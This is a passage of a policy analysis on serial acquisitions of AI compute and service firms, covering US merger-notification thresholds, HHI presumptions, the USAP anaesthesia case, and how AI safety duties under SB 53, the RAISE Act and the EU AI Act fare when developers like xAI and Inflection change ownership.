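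Eliason and colleagues attribute the decline to how the chains ran clinics. Reduced competition did not explain it. The results were similar whether or not a purchase made the local market more concentrated, and patients rarely changed clinics, mainly because of the travel. Just over half of the increase in profit came from the higher Epogen doses, because chains bought the drug at a discount. An independent clinic giving the same doses would have earned only 55% as much as a chain.

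A neocloud has no equivalent of Medicare's drug payments, so a buyer would not copy this strategy. It could still cut engineers, replace faulty chips more slowly or have each support worker serve more customers. Large customers can measure speed and outages and write penalties into their contracts, so they are better protected than dialysis patients. Smaller customers may have long contracts and, in late 2026, few cheaper alternatives.

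Isolation and logging are easier to neglect than speed, because customers can see at once that a program is running slowly but usually cannot tell that nobody has checked the logs for a month. An owner who must pay interest on a large loan could cut spending on isolation and logging for a long time before any customer noticed.

### When does a stronger buyer help?

The American Hospital Association (2019), which represents hospital owners in Washington, argues that size improves security because larger systems often have more money, experts and technology for protecting patients' data. That is plausible, and UnitedHealth's rebuilding of Change is an example of what a rich owner can do. But a buyer with more resources may not use them at the acquired firm in time.

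Takeovers can spread better management. Eliason and colleagues cite research on Japanese cotton mills in the early twentieth century, which became more profitable after acquisition because their new owners managed stock better and used more of the mills' capacity. These were efficiency gains, though, and the dialysis clinics also became more profitable.

Hospital quality provides a more direct test. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (2020) used data from 2007 to 2016 to compare acquired hospitals with similar ones that kept their owners. According to a summary by NIHCM, a health-research foundation, patients' ratings of their care at the average acquired hospital fell from the 50th percentile to the equivalent of the 41st by the third year after a takeover. The decline occurred mainly where the buyer's ratings were low. Hospitals with highly rated buyers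 showed no corresponding improvement.

So poor practices seem to spread more easily than good ones, perhaps because a new owner can cut staff with one decision, while good care depends on experienced staff and habits that new rules can't create. An owner can impose some security measures by rule, such as requiring multifactor authentication everywhere and checking whether each system has it, as UnitedHealth did after the attack. Good tenant isolation would probably take a strong buyer longer to transfer, because it requires engineers who understand how each fleet works.

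In Clement's data, breaches increased less when the buyer or the acquired hospital was a listed company, and when the acquired hospital was not in financial trouble. Clement thinks better-organised firms control risks better during a merger. Professional investors also seemed to reduce breaches before signing, perhaps because they have no hospital network to join to the new one. But private-equity firms were the buyers in fewer than 3% of the deals, so the evidence about them is weak.

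Given these findings, the cheapest neoclouds look like the riskiest purchases. A buyer who waits for a neocloud to run out of money may get its power connections at a lower price, but may find that its best engineers have left and nobody has updated its systems for months.

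## Does merger law catch a chain of small acquisitions?

US merger law allows the authorities to challenge a chain of small acquisitions, but they often do not know about the chain because companies must report only their larger deals in advance. Under the usual test for harm, the authorities also assess one purchase at a time, so a company with 25% of a market can reach 45% by buying small rivals one after another without any single purchase failing the test. Since December 2023, the authorities' guidelines have let them assess a series of purchases together. The best-known case against such a chain, involving a group of anaesthesia practices in Texas, took 31 months to reach a preliminary settlement.

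### Which deals must companies report?

The Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC enforce it. Companies could once complete a merger before either agency had reviewed it, and critics compared undoing one to "trying to unscramble an omelet", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies have had to report large deals before closing them.

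Whether a deal is large enough depends on its value and sometimes on the size of the two companies. The table shows the thresholds in effect since February 2026, from Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers.

| Value of the deal | Must the companies report it? |
|---|---|
| Up to $133.9 million | No |
| $133.9–535.5 million | Only if one side has at least $267.8 million in yearly sales or assets and the other has at least $26.8 million |
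| Over $535.5 million | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

For deals in the middle range of value, the reporting test counts only the assets of an acquired firm that manufactures nothing, unless its sales reach $267.8 million. An AI-service provider with sales of $100 million but assets of $20 million could therefore sell itself for $500 million without reporting the deal. Many AI-service providers probably have few assets on their books.

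To decide whether a deal must be reported, the law adds up what a buyer acquires from the same seller, including assets bought in the previous 180 days, but not what it acquires from different sellers. A fund could therefore spend $1 billion buying 100 IT-support firms from different sellers, at $10 million each, without reporting any of the purchases. General Catalyst's ventures could spend most of their money this way.

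A buyer who wants a large share of the world's compute could not avoid notification. CoreWeave would cost $48,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that price the $133.9 million notification threshold pays for about 2,800 of them. One per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would cost almost $10 billion. But a small fleet can matter in a small country, and debt lowers the price that counts toward the threshold. If a neocloud's business is worth $300 million and it owes $200 million, its shares might sell for $100 million, and the buyer would probably not have to report the purchase if the loans stayed in place. A US buyer is also exempt when it acquires shares in a foreign company whose US assets and US sales are each no more than $133.9 million.

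After reporting a deal, companies must usually wait 30 days before closing it, or 15 days in some bankruptcy sales. If the agencies do nothing, the deal can go ahead. An agency that is worried can demand more documents, which normally extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have supplied them. To stop the deal, it has to persuade a court. The agencies can also challenge a deal years after it closed, even one that was too small to report, but they seldom do.

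About 15–20% of US deals are large enough to report. A federal court found that 92% of reported deals lead to no investigation, while *Serial Acquisitions in Tech* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found 85%. If these figures are right, antitrust agencies investigate only about 1–3% of all deals before they close.

Companies sometimes arrange a deal to stay below the reporting threshold. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Healthcare Quarterly Update Q3 2026* (2026), two medical-device makers, Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech, agreed in July 2026 to pay a record $12 million over such a deal. Edwards had offered $115 million plus later payments for a Genesis subsidiary when the threshold was $119.5 million, and had separately agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis. The FTC treated the two agreements as one deal. It could not have used this argument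 against a fund that bought ten unrelated firms at $100 million each.

### The form that a court struck down

For about a year from February 2025, companies reporting a deal had to file an expanded form with details of certain acquisitions by both parties in the previous five years, partly to expose roll-ups. The FTC estimated that the average filing would take 68 hours to prepare instead of 37.

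Business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck the form down. An appeals court refused on 19 March to suspend that ruling while it considers the FTC's appeal, according to McDermott's *US M&A activity*. The agencies went back to the old form, but companies may still use the new one.

The Texas court held that the FTC had to show that the form's benefits outweighed its costs, which included about $139 million a year in fees for executives and lawyers. The FTC had not named one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped. The court's criticism of this evidence was reasonable, but even a better form would not have revealed most small purchases, because a buyer that never made a large deal would never have filled it in.

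In March, the agencies asked for comments on further changes. One would cover hire-and-license deals, such as Nvidia's with Groq. The agencies may also clarify that the exemption for passive investors does not cover investors who use their shares to influence how a company competes. They cannot change the basic size thresholds, because Congress set them.

### Why no single purchase looks harmful

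When the agencies review a merger between competitors, they use their 2023 Merger Guidelines. The Biden administration issued these, and the Trump administration has kept them, as Healthcare Dive reported. Under Guideline 1, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI, the sum of squared market shares, by more than 100 points and also does one of two things:

- it leaves the whole market with an HHI above 1,800, or
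- it gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market.

The companies can try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

A buyer with *b*% of the market adds 2*b* points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index when it acquires a firm with 1%, so the increase exceeds 100 points only if the buyer already has more than half the market. More generally, the increase exceeds 100 points only if the acquired firm's share is larger than (50 ÷ *b*)%.

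| Buyer's share | Points added by buying a 1% firm | Largest purchase that stays within 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (CoreWeave) | 8.6 | 11.6% |
| 10% | 20 | 5% |
| 17.5% (Microsoft) | 35 | 2.9% |
| 25% (Google) | 50 | 2% |
| 45% | 90 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 100 | 1% |

Suppose Google starts with 25% of a market whose HHI is 1,250 and buys twenty firms with 1% each, one at a time. Its share passes 30% with the sixth purchase and the HHI passes 1,800 with the tenth, so both size conditions are met from then on. But the tenth purchase adds only 68 points to the HHI and the twentieth only 88, so no single purchase triggers the presumption, although together they add 1,380 points.

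The order of the purchases can change the result. If a private-equity fund first combines five of those firms, the index rises by 20 points. If Google then buys the combined group, the index rises by another 250 points and Google's share reaches 30%. Google's next purchase would take it past 30%, but would raise the index too little to trigger the presumption. If the fund had combined six firms instead, selling the group to Google would have triggered it. Assembling a roll-up may therefore attract no attention even when selling it to a large competitor would.

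The agencies can object to a merger without the presumption by using evidence that the two firms compete closely, such as customers who switch between them. That takes more work, which is hard to justify for a firm with 1% of the market. The outcome also depends on which market they choose. A neocloud with a tiny share of the world's compute might have 20% of the capacity open to outside customers in its own country.

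### Judging the whole series

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 8*, added in 2023, allows federal antitrust agencies to examine a "pattern or strategy" of acquisitions in the same or related lines of business. They may look at documents about a company's plans and at its acquisition history, including deals it failed to complete and deals in other markets. They can then apply the other guidelines to the series as a whole.

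In the example above, counting Google's purchases together would trigger the presumption at the sixth. Google would then have 31% of the market, and its purchases would have added 330 points. The authorities could act before it bought the other fourteen firms.

A newcomer or SpaceX could still complete the same series of acquisitions, since neither would reach 30% of the market or take the concentration index past 1,800. This is defensible as competition policy, because a newcomer of that size may give Google and Microsoft a stronger rival. But it means the guideline does little to limit a private-equity fund with no compute of its own.

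The result would be different if the agencies treated neoclouds as a separate market. CoreWeave probably has between 21% and 34% of that segment, so even a few purchases, counted together, might trigger the presumption. CoreWeave could reply that its customers can go to Amazon or Microsoft.

Guideline 8 describes what the agencies may do and does not bind the courts. It also does not require companies to report anything, so an agency has to discover a chain of small purchases through complaints, news reports or a larger deal before it can judge them together.

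### What happens to deals that nobody reports

Companies seem to make more anticompetitive purchases when they do not have to report them. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) studies an abrupt increase in the US merger notification threshold that Congress enacted in 2000. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes nearly all of this increase in mergers to weaker scrutiny, which suggests that many companies had avoided such mergers because they expected the agencies to object.

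Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* examines takeovers of dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017. About 4,000 clinics changed owners, and the buyers had to report only about half of these changes. The FTC prevented around 300 takeovers. When a reported purchase would have made a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in up to about 90% of cases. It almost never intervened when a purchase exempt from reporting would have had the same effect, even if the buyer gained a local monopoly.

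Patients did worse after exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration. Survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann compared these clinics with others that were sold, which is meant to separate the effect of lost competition from the general effect of a new owner.

Eliason and colleagues, by contrast, blamed the practices that chains introduced rather than a loss of competition. If they are right, blocking only the purchases that reduced competition would have protected fewer patients. The disagreement matters for AI providers because merger law offers no remedy when a buyer neglects security but leaves competition unchanged.

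Wollmann estimates that reporting every dialysis takeover would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the agencies about $10 million. The estimate leaves out the companies' own costs, but these would not have reversed the result. Even if each of the roughly 2,000 exempt changes of ownership had needed a separate 37-hour filing, at $1,000 an hour, the companies would have paid about $74 million. But most of the benefit comes from the value placed on patients' lives, so the ratio of benefits to costs would be much lower for IT support or GPU rental.

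Dialysis is also unusual because patients need treatment several times a week and must use a nearby clinic. Many AI customers can buy from a supplier in another country. Wollmann's results are most relevant to those that cannot, such as a government that requires its data to stay in the country.

### How common are serial acquisitions?

Serial buying is common in the technology industry. Jin and colleagues examined deals from 2010 to 2023 in which a buyer gained majority control of a technology firm. Between a quarter and a third were serial, meaning that the buyer had already acquired a firm in the same or an adjacent category. Under this definition, CoreWeave's purchase of OpenPipe might be serial because CoreWeave had already bought Weights & Biases.

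Listed companies other than private-equity firms made more than half of the serial purchases, so a law aimed only at private equity would miss most of them. The later targets were on average larger and older than the first ones, which differs from the usual picture of a fund buying up tiny firms.

Jin and colleagues also simulated a rule that adds up the value of a buyer's purchases in one category. For most buyers, the authorities would have reviewed deals when they do now or a little sooner. In long series of purchases, they would have begun reviewing several deals or several years earlier. For the largest technology companies, the rule would mainly help authorities learn about small purchases and those with no published price.

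These results show how often companies make a series of acquisitions, but not how often this harms competition. For example, a cloud company may buy five software firms because their products work together. Some of the researchers have advised companies that the study covers, and Jin worked at Amazon from 2019 to 2020.

### US Anesthesia Partners

The private-equity firm Welsh Carson created US Anesthesia Partners (USAP) in 2012. According to the FTC's allegations, as summarised in Brach Eichler's *FTC Reaches Deal to Restore Competition in Texas Anesthesia Market*, USAP bought more than a dozen practices, with about 1,000 doctors and 750 nurses, and reached market shares of roughly 44–70% in large Texas cities. The FTC sued both companies in September 2023, three months before the agencies published Guideline 8, alleging that the acquisitions had let USAP raise prices and cost Texans tens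 of millions of dollars a year. USAP denies wrongdoing.

Jin and colleagues cite *Painful Bargaining* (2024), Aslihan Asil and colleagues' study of anaesthesia roll-ups, as evidence that private-equity firms' serial acquisitions can raise prices.

In May 2024 the judge let the case against USAP continue but dismissed Welsh Carson. The FTC had sued in federal court under a law that applies to current violations, and the complaint did not allege that Welsh Carson was still breaking the law. This makes it much harder to pursue the people who assemble roll-ups, since they usually plan to sell and may no longer control the company by the time an agency has gathered its evidence.

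The FTC could still bring a case in its own administrative court, and Welsh Carson settled in January 2025 to avoid one. The FTC announced these terms:

- Welsh Carson may not increase its investment in USAP and may have only one seat on its board, without the chair.
- It needs the FTC's approval before making any new investment in anaesthesia in the US, and any anaesthesia group in which it owns a majority needs approval for certain acquisitions.
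- It must give 30 days' notice of certain deals involving other doctors who work in hospitals.

The FTC's commissioners accepted the agreement by 5 votes to 0 and later made it final by 3 votes to 0. Welsh Carson paid no penalty and admitted nothing. It called the settlement "benign", according to Healthcare Dive. The order leaves the firm free to start a roll-up in another industry, such as IT support or neoclouds, where it would have to report only what any other buyer reports.

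USAP asked the judge in February 2026 to decide the case in its favour without a trial, but on 23 April it agreed to settle. The FTC's *Joint Motion to Stay Litigation* (2026) describes a binding agreement that would take 180 days to carry out. If USAP could not complete certain steps, the FTC could end the settlement and resume the case. The FTC kept the terms confidential because USAP had to negotiate with others to carry them out, but said they would restore a competitive market. This suggests USAP may have to sell or release some practices.

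The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas paused the case until 18 November in its *Order Granting Joint Motion to Stay Litigation* (2026). Georgetown Law's list of the court filings, *Federal Trade Commission v. U.S. Anesthesia Partners Inc. et al*, showed nothing further by August, and neither a final order nor the settlement terms appear to have become public since. The settlement also means the judge won't have to decide whether the series of purchases was illegal, so the case will give other courts no precedent unless it resumes. Patients are suing USAP separately. *Patients' Texas Anesthesia Rollup Suit Trimmed* (Koenig, 2026) reported that a judge had dismissed their claims about outpatient surgery centres but kept those about hospitals.

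A similar delay would matter more in AI compute. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about tenfold in the 31 months between the complaint against USAP and the preliminary settlement. By the time a court ordered a sale of data centres, their share of the market could have fallen from large to small. But their power connections and customer contracts would probably still be worth separating.

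### Buying a supplier

When a company buys a supplier, the HHI does not rise, so the agencies have to look for other kinds of harm. In 2026, the FTC considered the quantum-computer developer IonQ's purchase of SkyWater, a chip manufacturer that also serves IonQ's rivals. According to Mondaq, FTC staff thought IonQ might delay or refuse work for those rivals and might learn their technical secrets.

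Chairman Andrew Ferguson wanted IonQ to accept conditions requiring it to treat SkyWater's customers equally, keep their information separate, help them move to other manufacturers and tell the FTC before buying more chip factories. Ferguson thought the short-term risk was significant because changing manufacturers is slow and expensive. Commissioner Mark Meador, the FTC's only other member, saw too little evidence of harm. SkyWater supplied a small fraction of the relevant market, well below the 50% at which the guidelines generally infer a degree of monopoly power. Rivals had alternatives, and IonQ had reasons to keep serving them.

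The FTC's staff had negotiated conditions for the deal, but the commissioners split 1–1. Both thought a lawsuit would be a poor use of resources, so the agency closed its investigation in July and the deal went ahead without conditions.

OpenAI's purchase of a neocloud that also served Anthropic would raise the same two concerns. Under Meador's reasoning, the FTC would probably allow it, since even CoreWeave owns only about 4% of the world's compute. Ferguson's reasoning might justify conditions on the purchase because of the cost of moving a large training run. A developer buying several neoclouds could argue each time that its latest target was too small to matter.

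Courts have also been sceptical of objections to such deals. Ferguson cited four government defeats, including the government's failed attempt to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change Healthcare. Change suffered a cyberattack in 2024, after the purchase, but the court had no reason under competition law to consider whether UnitedHealth would protect Change's login portal.

### Can a failing neocloud sell to anyone?

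If many neoclouds run out of money, some may ask the agencies to allow an otherwise illegal sale under the failing-firm defence. The defence assumes that competition suffers less if a competitor buys a company than if the company disappears. Courts have accepted it since 1930. A company must show that it probably cannot pay its debts and is unlikely to be reorganised in bankruptcy, as Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) explains. It must also have looked for a buyer that would do less harm to competition.

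The FTC recently applied the last requirement to Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital that lost more than $37 million on its operations in 2025. OhioHealth, which owned 16 hospitals, agreed to take it over, but FTC staff objected and told Fairfield to search more widely. Fairfield then found several interested buyers and joined Adena Health, which had no hospital in the area. Ferguson and Meador wrote that financial distress does not justify every merger. According to Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026), the FTC expects a seller to approach the full range of buyers, give them enough time and equal information, deal with them in good faith, and seriously consider offers that raise no competition concerns.

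Many neoclouds would find the failing-firm defence hard to use. Their chips and power connections would usually survive a bankruptcy, and creditors could keep the business running, as Thrasio's creditors did. A hyperscaler buying a neocloud would also have to show that no private-equity fund or smaller cloud company had made a reasonable offer. This requirement favours buyers with little compute, including a newcomer that plans to buy many neoclouds.

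Time may be a greater problem than the legal test. Fairfield joined Adena ten months after it announced the OhioHealth deal. At its third-quarter rate, CoreWeave would lose another $2.4 billion in ten months. But a small neocloud would rarely need the defence, because its sale would add too few points to the HHI to be presumed harmful.

### Rules outside the US

The EU and UK give their authorities a better chance of noticing small purchases. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to tell the European Commission about every planned acquisition in the digital sector, whatever its size, as Jin and colleagues explain. The rule covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but not CoreWeave or a private-equity fund buying neoclouds. The UK has had a similar rule since January 2025 for firms it designates as having "strategic market status".

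Several European countries also have call-in powers, which let an authority examine deals below the normal thresholds. In 2024 Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli firm whose software shares GPUs among users, and referred it to the European Commission, which approved it. An authority can use these powers only if it hears about a deal, so a chain of obscure purchases might still escape review.

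The European Commission began reviewing its merger guidelines in 2025. These guidelines explain how officials judge mergers but do not determine which ones companies must report. A revision could therefore make it easier to challenge a serial buyer, but officials might still not learn about some of its purchases.

Australia first made merger notification compulsory in 2026, and its new rules add together a buyer's similar purchases over three years. South Africa changed its law in 2019 so that its competition authority could address serial acquisitions.

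### Should repeat buyers have to give notice?

The US could add up a buyer's purchases in the same way. Suppose a fund buys IT-support firms for $10 million each. If the existing $133.9 million threshold applied to the total, the fund would have to report its fourteenth purchase. The HART Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would treat all the homes that one buyer acquires in a calendar year as a single acquisition. Congress has not enacted a general version for companies.

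Some US states have added their own rules, but these would not expose most roll-ups of AI firms. Washington, Colorado and California require companies to send the state a copy of their federal filing, so their laws miss deals that have no federal filing. Other state laws cover small deals but apply only to healthcare.

Reporting can also hurt sellers. Many founders and investors put money into a start-up hoping that a larger company will buy it. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that banning start-up acquisitions would reduce the number of new start-ups by 8–20%. A notice requirement should have a much smaller effect, since most sales would still go ahead. But a start-up that is almost out of money might not survive a 30-day wait, and a buyer might use the delay to negotiate a lower price.

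A short notice with no waiting period would avoid much of this harm. Wollmann recommends a simpler filing for small deals, which could list the buyer, the seller, the price and the buyer's earlier purchases in the same business. The agencies could still investigate, but they would have to undo a harmful deal rather than block it before it closed. If the requirement began only with, say, a buyer's fifth purchase in three years, most companies that buy a single start-up would not have to file.

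The FTC would also need enough staff and commissioners to use the information. It had only two commissioners during the IonQ and USAP decisions, and a disagreement between them prevented it from imposing conditions on IonQ. Wollmann expects that companies would propose fewer harmful mergers if they had to report them, which would limit the extra work.

Notifying authorities of small acquisitions would help most with AI-service providers, because purchases of these companies can go unnoticed for years. Authorities already learn of the sale of any neocloud large enough to affect the world's supply of compute. For those deals, it matters more whether authorities count the buyer's earlier acquisitions when judging the latest one.

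## Which safety duties and checks survive a change of owner?

When a buyer acquires an AI developer's shares, the developer keeps its duties under the new American and European AI laws, because the company that owes them still exists. A buyer that acquires only a model may have far fewer duties, at least until it retrains the model heavily. A hire-and-license deal leaves the duties with the original firm, which may no longer have the staff to carry them out. Voluntary promises are the easiest to lose, since a new owner can rewrite them. Five months after SpaceX bought xAI, xAI issued a safety framework that no longer included two of its numerical limits.

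Most firms in a roll-up never owed these duties, because the laws cover companies that train the most powerful models. Neoclouds rent out chips, and IT-support firms use models that others trained. Cloud companies have separate rules, and the customers of firms that test or monitor AI depend mostly on their contracts.

### Three forms of deal

A buyer of shares acquires the whole company, including its contracts, debts and legal duties. A buyer of assets chooses what to take, such as a model's weights or a data centre, and normally leaves the seller's liabilities behind. US courts make exceptions, for example when the buyer is little more than the seller under a new name. A hire-and-license deal transfers neither the company nor its liabilities.

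| Safeguard | Shares bought | Assets bought | Staff hired, technology licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Same company, with the buyer's revenue now counting toward the size threshold | Perhaps nobody, if the buyer trains no frontier models | Original company; the buyer only for its own models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same company, which must update its ownership statement | As in California, though a new statement is due | Original company; the buyer only for its own models |
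| EU AI Act | Same company | Unclear until the buyer retrains the model | Original company; the buyer for new models it releases |
| Voluntary commitments | Same company, but the new owner can change them | Nobody, unless the buyer adopts them | Original company, perhaps without the people who made them |
| Cloud companies' duties | Same company | The buyer, once it runs the service | Original company |
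| Testing and monitoring contracts | Same company, unless customers may leave | The buyer, often only if customers agree | Original company, perhaps without its testers |

The assets column is based on the wording of the rules and on general contract law. The AI developers discussed below changed owners in the other two ways.

### Who "has trained" a model?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, define the companies they bind in almost identical words. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person or company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous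 calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

A share purchase can add to or reduce these duties, because the revenue of a developer's affiliates counts toward the threshold. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. If a private-equity fund bought a developer with revenue of $100 million, and the fund's other companies brought in $2 billion, the developer would count as large and would have to publish a framework. If a technology group sold the same developer to the developer's own managers, the developer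 would be below the threshold and could eventually stop publishing a framework.

SB 53's definitions and main duties do not address the sale of a model. Under a literal reading, an investment fund that bought a model's weights and sold access to the model would not be a frontier developer, because it had trained nothing. The seller would still be one, but it could shut down after paying its creditors. A little further training might not make the fund a frontier developer either, because the definition also depends on how much computing power the fund itself has used or intends to use. A court might count the seller's training too, since the law adds later fine-tuning to the original run when measuring the computing power used to train a model.

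The gap is narrower when the buyer is a company such as Google that trains frontier models itself. A large developer's framework has to cover its frontier models, and a court would probably count a model it had bought as one of them.

Licensing can leave incidents unreported. A frontier developer has to report incidents that involve its own models, but a licensee may be running a copy on its own machines. California gives the developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so if the licensee doesn't tell the developer, the 15 days may never start.

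### The clause New York removed

Under the bill published by the New York State Senate, a person who received "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model from a seller who kept none would be considered the large developer. *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, shows that the clause was still in the bill when it went to the governor.

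The governor signed the bill in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the entire text before it had taken effect, and the new version has no such clause. Legislators may not have meant to remove it, because it was part of the old definition of a large developer, which depended on spending on compute. The amendment replaced that definition with one based on revenue, closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

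New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the statement's information changes materially. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or did in the previous five years. If the parent is listed on a stock exchange, the statement only has to list owners of 50% or more. An investor who built up a 40% stake in a listed parent would therefore not have to be listed, although US securities law would require that investor to report the stake to the SEC.

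It is unclear who should file after an asset sale, because the duty falls on large frontier developers and the buyer may not be one. The filing also gives the state no power to refuse a buyer. The state can charge $1,000 a day for a missing statement, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the combined revenue of any covered developer and its affiliates. Other violations, such as a developer's failure to follow its own framework, carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

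### The EU's "provider"

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. "Placing" means making the model available there for the first time.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give examples of who counts as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. If one company has another build a model for it and then releases the model, the first company is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's website, the developer is the provider, and whoever runs the website is not. None of the examples involves a merger or the sale of a model, and the Commission wants each case assessed individually.

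A company that bought a model already on sale in Europe could argue that the seller remained the provider because the seller had placed it on the market. Regulators could reply that selling the model under a new name places it on the market again. Under the Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system already on the market, such as software that ranks job applicants, becomes its provider. The Act has no matching rule for general-purpose models.

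Heavy retraining would settle whether the buyer counts as the provider. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, a company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The usual test is whether the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If a buyer acquires a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁵.

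- With 10²⁵ operations of further training, the buyer would probably be neither the provider in Europe nor, on the literal reading, a frontier developer in California.
- With 5 × 10²⁵, it would become the European provider but might still escape California's definition.
- With more than 10²⁶, it would be covered in both places.

The Commission would often know the size of the original training run, because a provider must notify it within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the provider learns that it will. A sale does not trigger this duty.

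### xAI under SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). xAI's shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, or in some cases cash, according to Liberal.gr's *Quartz για τη συγχώνευση SpaceX-xAI*, which cites an article in Quartz. Because this was a share deal, xAI kept its duties under the new owner. SpaceX acknowledged this in May, when its prospectus listed the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the risks facing its xAI subsidiary, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

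The framework changed more than the duty to have one.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted questions about biology and chemistry | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | No number |
| Honesty under pressure | The model must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK | No number |
| Tests of dangerous knowledge | Four named public tests | "Public and internal benchmarks", unnamed |
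| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | Also large-scale manipulation |
| Security of the model's weights | Enough to stop a motivated thief not backed by a state | A written goal that also considers state-sponsored attackers |

The first column comes from xAI (2025) and the second from xAI (2026). The newer framework is broader, and in it the company promises a full assessment of systemic risk at least once a year. But outsiders can no longer check whether a given model is within the company's limits, because the company says only that it will judge whether the risk is acceptable. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* still has a section on a version of the honesty test, so the company still measures honesty but publishes no limit to compare the result with.

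The timing does not prove that SpaceX caused the change. xAI's lawyers may have rewritten the document for European regulators. The June framework borrows its terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission was due to gain the power to fine providers of such models in August 2026. The models had also improved. In December xAI wrote that they were worse at hacking than a human professional, but by June it said frontier models could give attackers meaningful help.

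xAI also had trouble keeping its promises before the purchase. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the company violated the safety policy it published in August 2025 almost at once, when it released Grok Code Fast 1.

SB 53 lets a new owner loosen a large developer's safety limits by rewriting its safety framework. The developer has to follow its framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law requires the developer to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but doesn't specify what those thresholds should be.

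The company that owes the duties may also have changed. Musk said in May that xAI would "be dissolved as a separate company", according to Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*. In a merger, a subsidiary's duties normally pass to the surviving company. If the subsidiary instead sold its models to another company and closed, regulators would face the same questions as in any other asset sale.

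xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. The June framework came from xAI LLC, while SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a filing under EU rules, names SpacexAI LLC as the provider of Grok 4.6 and gives a representative in Estonia. If that is the same company with a new name, nothing has moved. Either way, European regulators have a named company to pursue for the newest model.

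### Inflection after its staff left

In July 2023, Inflection AI and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, such as having outside experts test new models before release and protecting unreleased weights. In March 2024, Microsoft licensed Inflection's models and hired most of its staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.

Microsoft had made the same commitments, so its promises covered the new work of the staff who moved there from Inflection. Inflection's promises stayed with Inflection, which turned to selling AI to businesses under a new chief executive.

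Inflection's new management then signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Inflection and 15 other companies, including Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Microsoft and xAI published documents, though xAI's was a draft. Inflection appears never to have published one.

This probably did little harm, because Inflection had stopped competing to build the most powerful models, so a framework had less to govern. But it shows that a list of signatories can become misleading after a hire-and-license deal. Someone still using Inflection's chatbot, Pi, could see the company's name on both sets of commitments without learning that most of the people behind the first set had left.

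### What cloud companies owe

The rules that a neocloud's buyer takes on apply mainly to whoever runs the service, so a company that buys only the assets becomes bound by them when it starts running the machines. The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, requires most cloud and data-centre companies of medium size or larger to manage security risks and to warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. The size test generally counts the rest of a company's group, so a neocloud with 30 employees could come under the directive if a large company buys it.

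Cloud companies must also register details such as their addresses, contacts and IP address ranges with EU authorities, and report changes within three months. The register has no entry for the owner, so a share purchase that leaves these details unchanged need not appear in it.

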